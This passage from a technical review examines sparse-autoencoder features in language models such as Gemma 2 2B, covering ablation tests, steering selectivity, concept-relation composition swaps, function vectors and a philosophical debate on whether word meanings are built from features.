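A set can pass the comparison with random features and still damage the wrong things. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, and selected the features that fired more strongly on the ungrammatical sentences. If these features detect errors and make the model treat such sentences as unlikely, ablating them should meet three conditions:

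1. Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, and more so than after ablating a random set of the same size.
2. Grammatical sentences hardly change. Their average log-likelihood moves by less than 0.05, and the change does not differ significantly from that with a random set.
3. The ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, again in comparison with a random set.

The tests covered 13 kinds of grammatical rule in six models, which gives 78 combinations. The features met the first condition in at least one layer for 61 combinations, but met the first two in the same layer for only 15. They met all three conditions for four combinations, and only one of those four results was statistically significant.

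Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows how the first condition can mislead. Ablating 15 selected features in one layer raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.02. But ablating the selected features also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The features clearly affect the model, but they seem to concern how likely a sentence is in general rather than whether it contains an error.

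The third condition is stricter than its description because Hardy and Padó calculate it from the likelihoods after the ablation, without subtracting the model's original preference. In the agreement example, ungrammatical sentences gained slightly more than grammatical ones but still scored 0.12 lower afterwards, so the features failed the condition. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because most combinations had already failed one of the first two conditions.

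Making the set smaller did not solve the problem, because ablating only the best feature still changed grammatical sentences too much in most cases. If the same is true of the verb sets in the Gemma 2 study, dropping some of their features may not restore the lost accuracy.

Similar conditions would apply to the "love" union. Ablating it should lower the probability of *amor* more than ablating a random set does, leave *perro* almost unchanged when the prompt asks about "dog", and affect "love" far more than "dog". The translation sets have a fair chance of passing, given how well the model still performed the other tasks after ablation. The verb sets would probably fail the second condition.

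### Separate features with shared effects

Deng and colleagues attribute some of the damage within translation to features that the sets share, but two sets can interfere without sharing any. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area to study how SAEs represent these concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Each concept was spread over many features, but most features were sensitive to only one concept. A classifier needed at least ten features before adding more brought diminishing returns.

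They then steered the model with the feature that had the strongest estimated effect on each concept, by setting its activation to five times its maximum. Classifiers on the last layer measured how much the intended concept and the others changed. The selectivity score for a feature is

$$S = \frac{\text{change in the intended concept}}{\text{sum of the changes in all other concepts}} .$$

In Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAEs had an average score of about 0.25. At that score, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. A past-tense feature can disturb nine other values (two for voice, three for sentiment and four for subject area), so they would change on average 0.44 times as much as the tense. A few features scored much higher, the best above 1.

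When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the changes in log-odds were almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering with each feature alone, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. The features did not interfere with each other, but each still affected concepts it was not supposed to represent. A lack of interaction between two sets is therefore not evidence that either one is specific.

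Zeroing a feature is usually a milder intervention than setting it to five times its maximum, so ablation may cause fewer side effects than these scores suggest. But dropping the features that the verb sets share with other tasks might not make the sets specific. Researchers would still have to ablate each verb set and check its effect on countries and translations.

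## Whether concepts and relations compose inside the model

A concept and a relation compose if the model represents them separately and combines the two to get its answer. A model that composes can find Nigeria's currency using the representation of Nigeria that it uses in other questions and the representation of currency that it uses for other countries. A model that doesn't compose has to store each answer separately. Deng and colleagues conclude that many of their components compose, an argument with three premises:

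1. The concept and the relation have separate representations, which the model reuses in other pairs.
2. Swapping one of them changes only its part of the answer. On a question about China's capital, replacing China with Nigeria gives "Abuja", and replacing capital with currency gives "yuan".
3. Swapping both gives the answer for the new pair, here "naira".

The argument for composition depends on different pairs sharing sets of features. If every pair had its own sets, amplifying those for Nigeria's currency could produce "naira" even in a model that had memorised all its answers. The country task has 13 sets for 30 pairs, and the translation task has 14 for 33. The verb task has 80 sets for 40 pairs because each pair has its own verb set and transformation set. Successful swaps of countries and words are therefore better evidence of composition than successful swaps of verbs.

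### Swapping countries, words and verbs

For each swap, the researchers ablated the sets for what the prompt asked and amplified the sets for the target. The table shows how often Gemma 2 2B then gave the target answer.

| Swap | Countries | Words | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concept, same relation | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Same concept, new relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| New concept and new relation | 90% | 64% | 19% |

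The country results support all three premises. When the researchers replaced China with Nigeria in a question about China's main language, the model gave *English* a probability of 71%. English would be a likely guess for many countries, but the next most likely tokens included *Yoruba*, *Igbo* and the beginning of *Hausa*, all Nigerian languages. When they changed a question about China's currency into one about Nigeria's capital, *Abuja* got 70% and *Lagos*, the country's largest city, got 25%. A few combinations did much worse. For example, swapping both parts to reach Japan's currency worked on only 22% of prompts.

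In the translation task, changing the language almost always worked, but success in changing the word depended on the target word. The success rate was 100% for "learn" and "love" and 47% for "fish" and "here". When the researchers replaced "love" with "red" inside the model as it translated "love" into French, *rouge* and *Rouge* together got 74% of the probability. The next most likely token was *Sang* ("blood"), which suggests that the "red" set carries a meaning and not just a list of translations.

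If the two swaps succeeded independently, the success rate for both would be the product of the separate rates. That gives 89% for countries, close to the actual 90%, and 74% for words, compared with an actual 64%. The two swaps seem to interfere with each other slightly in translation. Success rates are a coarse measure because each answer is scored only as a success or a failure. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a finer test, in which researchers keep or remove every subset of the chosen features, hold the rest of the activation fixed, and check whether the joint effect is the sum of the separate ones.

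For verbs, swapping both the verb and the relation worked in 19% of cases, which is higher than the product of 11%. Most of the successes came from swaps to the first-letter relation, which worked in 79% of cases. Swaps to capitalisation worked in 16% of cases and swaps to synonyms in 2%, while swaps to antonyms or the past tense never worked.

The first-letter successes are probably not composition, because the first-letter sets, which the researchers built separately for each verb, seem to contain the letter itself. Replacing another verb with "possess" worked on only 6% of prompts, and with "sink" on 20%, yet when the researchers also changed the relation to the first letter, the model gave *P* and *S* every time. Another result supports this explanation. When they swapped both parts but left the new verb's set unamplified, verbs still succeeded 16% of the time, while translations fell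 to 1%.

### Scoring and steering strength

Deng and colleagues scored swaps leniently, counting an answer of up to five tokens as correct if it contained an accepted string. When they changed a question about China's language into one about Nigeria's capital, the model gave *Lagos* a 73% probability as the next token and *Abuja* 23%, but its full answer included both cities and so counted as correct. In translation, an answer only had to begin with a correct word, so *Rotwein* ("red wine") counted as a correct translation of "red".

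Some swaps also don't require the answer to change. France, Germany and Spain share the euro, and Nigeria, the UK and the USA have English as their accepted language. These overlaps affect 12 of the 270 country swaps, too few to change the 96% much.

The choice of steering strength matters more. The researchers raise a feature's activation by a fraction of its highest recorded value, and this fraction is the strength. They tried strengths in steps of 0.05 and reported the one with the highest success rate on the same prompts. The table shows the success rates for swapping the concept at the five lowest strengths.

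| Strength | Countries | Words | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 75% | 48% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 51% | 30% |
| 0.15 | 84% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 3% | 6% |

With 270 country swaps, picking the best strength can't have produced the 96% success rate by luck. But that choice hides how narrow the useful range is, since doubling the strength from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the rate almost in half. For words and verbs, the best strength was the lowest nonzero one tested, so an even lower strength might have worked better. Changing the translation language was much less sensitive to strength, and succeeded 98% of the time at every strength from 0.25 to 0.40.

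Using a single strength for all five verb relations also lowered some results. With a separate strength for each relation, changing the relation worked in up to 50% of cases for capitalisation, instead of 31%, and 87.5% for the first letter, instead of 81%. Success for the past tense rose only from 0% to 3.1%, or one prompt in 32, and synonyms and antonyms stayed at 0%.

### Where the sets lie in the model

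Most concept sets start in the first layer, including eight of the ten country components and the sets for all the words and verbs. Some, such as those for China and "love", continue through nearly all the layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" lie mostly in the early and middle ones. The relation sets for country facts and translation languages come later, mostly in the last quarter to half of the model. Those for verb transformations span a wider range of layers but are densest in the later ones.

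Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things first and abstract relations later. A simpler explanation for the early start of concept sets is that the concept word is in the prompt, so its token vector already identifies it. The word "Spanish" is also in the prompt, but the Spanish set starts late, probably because it represents the language the model is about to write in rather than the word itself.

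This order fits composition, because the model could identify the concept early and then use the relation to select a fact about it. The order also fits the additive account of factual recall that Chughtai and colleagues gave for other models.

### Answers that mix the old question with the new

Some failed swaps show that ablation left part of the original question in place. When Deng and colleagues replaced "fish" with other words, the model often produced translations of words related to water. Replacing it with "here" gave the Spanish and German words for "sea", and replacing it with "run" gave the Spanish word for "river". They suggest that other features related to water survived the ablation and combined with the new word, since a sea is a place and a river runs. If so, the "fish" set misses some relevant features, but those features still combine meaningfully with the new word. The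 evidence is a handful of examples, which the researchers call anecdotal.

One intervention tried to change the model's answer from the antonym of "break" to the capitalised form of "include", and the model answered "Exclude". The answer has the new verb and the capital letter, but the swap failed because the ablation had not removed the antonym relation. The result is still fairly good evidence of composition, since the model applied that relation to a verb that wasn't in the prompt.

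The capitalisation set seems to represent a style of writing rather than an operation on one word. Amplifying it on other verb questions made the model write phrases such as "The Past Tense Of The Word" and "The First Letter Of The". Swapping the verb in a capitalisation question worked only 18% of the time, because the model usually wrote the new verb without a capital. For "hide", it wrote the whole word in capitals.

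"Possess" and "sink" caused failures whether they were the verb in the prompt or the target. When the target was the past tense of "sink", the model answered "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. Both are past-tense verbs starting with S, so the "sink" set may represent the first letter more reliably than the meaning, which absorption could explain.

### Why changing a verb's relation failed

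The model could sometimes apply a relation to a verb that it had not read. When the researchers left the relation in the prompt and swapped only the verb, the model gave a synonym of the new verb in 61% of cases, an antonym in 45% and the past tense in 61%. The failures in the verb results occurred when the relation had to come from an amplified set of features, so they do not show that the model is unable to compose verbs with relations.

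One explanation for the zero success rate is that the researchers chose poor sets, since ablating the verb sets damaged unrelated tasks. Amplifying the past-tense sets also seems to have broken the model. Its five most likely tokens were the same for a question about capitalising "include" and one about the first letter of "break", and they included *AddTagHelper* and other fragments unrelated to either verb. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a reusable representation of the past tense.

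Deng and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on what the relations mean. A set for capital cities can raise the scores of all capitals, but there is no fixed list of synonyms to raise, because whether a word is a synonym depends on the verb, and often on its sense and part of speech.

Suppose the Nigeria set adds 3 to the logits of "Abuja", "naira" and "English", and the capital set adds 3 to "Abuja", "Beijing" and "Paris". Together they raise "Abuja" by 6 and every other word by at most 3. Adding fixed sets doesn't work for antonyms, however. Almost every common verb is the antonym of something, so a fixed antonym set would have to raise nearly all of them, and adding the same amount to every verb leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. To get from "like" to "hate", the model has to compute something that depends on the input verb.

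This explains synonyms and antonyms well but not the past tense. A "like" set could raise "like", "likes" and "liked", and a past-tense set could raise "liked", "was" and "broke". "Liked" would then be raised the most, because both sets raise it. The researchers argue that a dedicated module for the past tense would be inefficient because every verb has a past tense. That is possible, but the poor quality of the sets explains the result at least as well.

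They also suggest that attention heads carry these relations as function vectors. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors for over 40 simple tasks, including antonyms, capitalisation and the past tense. They took a small set of heads $A$, only ten in the model GPT-J, and averaged each head's output over prompts with solved examples of a task $t$. The function vector is the sum of these averages:

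$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}_t .$$

Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream on a prompt without examples made the models more accurate at the task. The vector is the same for every word, so it doesn't contain the answer. The later layers have to combine it with the word in the prompt, and producing an antonym requires this kind of operation.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests function vectors in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-J on tasks similar to those in the Gemma 2 study. In one comparison, four versions of the vectors scored between 0.57 and 0.82 on antonyms and between 0.47 and 0.96 on the past tense, but only between 0.27 and 0.40 on countries' languages. SAE steering succeeded 95% of the time in changing the relation to a country's language, but never for antonyms or the past tense. This contrast fits the idea that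 models handle the two kinds of relation differently.

However, attention heads alone can't explain the failure, because heads write their output to the residual stream, which the Gemma 2 study's SAEs decompose. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can also take a "task vector" directly from the stream, without looking for particular heads, and use it as an intervention in the same way. If the relation is in the stream, either the SAEs spread it over many features or the selection procedure missed the features that carry it. For example, a feature for "apply this rule to the word" might never rank among the five most active, or might be excluded because its activation density is too high.

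Function vectors may also work better in some models than in others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they can transfer a range of tasks, but that attempts to use them in Gemma 3 models on prompts without examples had not yet succeeded. For Gemma 2 2B, a direct test would be to extract the function vector for the past tense, find the SAE features it activates, and steer with those. If that worked, poor feature selection would be the main cause of the zero success rate.

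### Whether "yellow shovel" keeps the features of "shovel"

Composition could also mean that the features for a phrase are the union of the features for its parts. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this prediction.

The first experiments used artificial activations, made by adding known directions that were nearly perpendicular. SAEs trained on these activations were tested by comparing the features active on a sum of two directions with the union of the features active on each direction alone. In the basic experiments, the overlap between the two sets mostly scored between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. SAEs that were much too small for the number of directions matched the union poorly, but wider ones usually matched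 it well. An SAE's active features can therefore match the union when the activations are sums of separate parts.

For real models, they used 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which features were active on the noun's own tokens. If $S_0$ is the set for the noun alone and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the share of lost features is

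$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|} .$$

If "shovel" has ten active features and seven of them remain in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%, however many new features appear.

The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its features. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and losses tended to be larger in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

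Many of the lost features had been active earlier in the model. Bolik and colleagues checked this by applying the SAE from the layer where a feature was missing to the activations of earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun. Most of these then received an input close to zero on the noun, so they seem to have faded rather than been cancelled by something pointing in the opposite direction. In Mistral 7B, however, the inputs were strongly negative.

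Absorption could explain the losses if a specific feature for yellow tools replaced a general one for shovels. But the Gemma SAEs in the study are Matryoshka SAEs, which developers train at several sizes at once to reduce absorption, and their losses were broadly similar to those of the other SAEs. This is fairly weak evidence against absorption, because the other SAEs belong to different models, which could also affect the losses, and because Matryoshka training reduces absorption without eliminating it.

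Bolik and colleagues also considered interference, in which the adjective's directions happen to push some of the noun's features below their thresholds. They simulated it by adding random feature directions to the noun's activation, scaled to the same length as the activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this caused losses as large as the real ones. The simulation did not reproduce the growth of the real losses in later layers, and it affected other model families quite differently even though their real losses were similar. They conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but doesn't fully explain them. A real adjective may change the activation less than the simulation does, and in less random directions, so the simulation only roughly estimates how much interference to expect.

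The loss rate also counts a feature barely above its threshold as much as the strongest one, and no ablation tested whether the lost features affected the output. In GPT-2's Top-K SAEs, the number of active features is fixed, so every new feature has to displace an old one and the union prediction can't hold exactly. A useful control would be to add a word that doesn't change the noun's meaning, as in "This is also a shovel", and measure how many features disappear when only the context changes.

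These differences may explain why countries looked much more stable in the Gemma 2 study. In that study, "capital city" or "currency" came before "China" in the prompt and could have changed its representation, yet the top China component was the same in both cases. That component contains only features that were among the strongest on some token and whose activations correlated with those of other features, while Bolik and colleagues count every active feature. A concept's strong features may stay the same while its weaker ones vary with context. Measuring the loss separately for strong and weak features would test this.

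The same study clustered words by how many features they shared. In the smallest Gemma model, the clusters matched human categories such as birds with a score of up to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clustering by the original activations instead gave up to 0.47. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but neither method reproduced such rankings. Shared features are therefore no better a guide to human concepts than the activations from which the SAE derives them.

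### Adding two features together

If the later layers can combine two concepts, adding both directions to the stream should produce something that has both meanings. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give some examples of this. They trained the upper layers of Gemma 3 27B to describe in words whatever feature direction they added at layer 16. For a single feature, they add the direction $\hat{v}$, of length 1, to the activation $h$:

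$$h' = h + 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v} ,$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at that point. For two features, each direction gets a coefficient of 0.1, so the total stays the same.

Combining a feature described as "love and enthusiasm" with one described as "coffee and its contexts" gave "love of coffee". Features for river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and features for coffee and morning gave "morning coffee". The combined descriptions are usually more than two labels joined by "and", so the upper layers can connect two features in a sensible way.

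Meng and colleagues present these as selected examples and give no success rate for pairs. Even for single features, the descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for only 52% of the 1,000 features in one test. Some of the effect could also come from the training, because the researchers trained the upper layers to write short, natural descriptions, and "love of coffee" is the most natural phrase that contains both words.

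A sum also doesn't depend on order, so the sum of the "love" and "coffee" vectors can't specify that coffee is the object. The roles are clear here anyway, because coffee can only be the thing loved, but "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" would have the same sum. The roles are also unambiguous in the Gemma 2 study's tasks, because China can only be the country and "capital" can only be the relation. The results therefore don't show how a model tracks roles when two concepts could swap them.

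### Whether word meanings are made of features

The steering experiments concern how a model combines "Nigeria" with "capital". A separate philosophical debate concerns whether the meaning of a single word is a combination of features. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses the name "feature composition view" for the claim that word meanings are built this way. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of the features "masculine", "royal" and "leader", among others, each to some degree. Context could then add or remove features, so that "lion" in "toy lion" loses "ferocious" and gains "cuddly".

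The rival position is holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism because they place words with similar meanings close together. On this view, "king" means what it does because it lies near "queen" and "prince" and further from "breakfast". Grindrod defends a version in which only these relations matter, so two models with different dimensions can represent the same meanings.

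An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding up features, but Grindrod argues that this doesn't show the features are units of meaning. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, so the same column could be used to rebuild many different words. Yet nobody would call the columns parts of the words' meanings, even though they are parts of the printed words.

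The steering results answer part of this objection. Exchanging sets of features reliably changes the model's answer from China's capital to Nigeria's, which exchanging strips of paper would not do. The sets therefore play a role in the model that corresponds to their meaning. But each set stands for a whole country or relation, so the results support composition between words but not the claim that the meaning of "Nigeria" has parts, and a holist can accept them.

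Grindrod also raises an older problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If the meaning of "red" contains the part "colour", then removing that part should leave something that distinguishes red from other colours without itself being a colour. It's hard to see what that could be. Features also come in degrees, and it's unclear what halving the "royal" part of "king" would mean. Grindrod leaves this problem open. It matters more for a theory of meaning than for an account of the model, which can halve an activation whether or not the result corresponds to any possible meaning.

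The main argument against the feature composition view is that features can be too specific to serve as the basic parts of other meanings. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B includes features for roofing materials, air conditioning systems and the "namespace" keyword in programming. In a small one-layer model, four features account for nearly all of the activation on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, and one of them, for forms of the word "grow", supplies most of the meaning. Splitting and absorption make features even more specific.

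This is a good objection to treating current SAE features as a dictionary of basic meanings, but the model could still have basic units of meaning that SAEs fail to find. The adjective experiment is also inconclusive. It makes sense for a noun to lose features in "toy lion", but "yellow" should not remove anything essential to a shovel. The losses are therefore a problem for the feature composition view unless the lost features are unimportant.

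Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on the same level as words, and that holism can include them in its network of similarities. However, the network must consist of separate points, while the model's space is continuous, so there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that most of these directions have no meaning, because there is no reason to expect a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. Holism therefore works only if the meaningful features are countable, and Grindrod supports that claim with intuitions about meaning rather than measurements.
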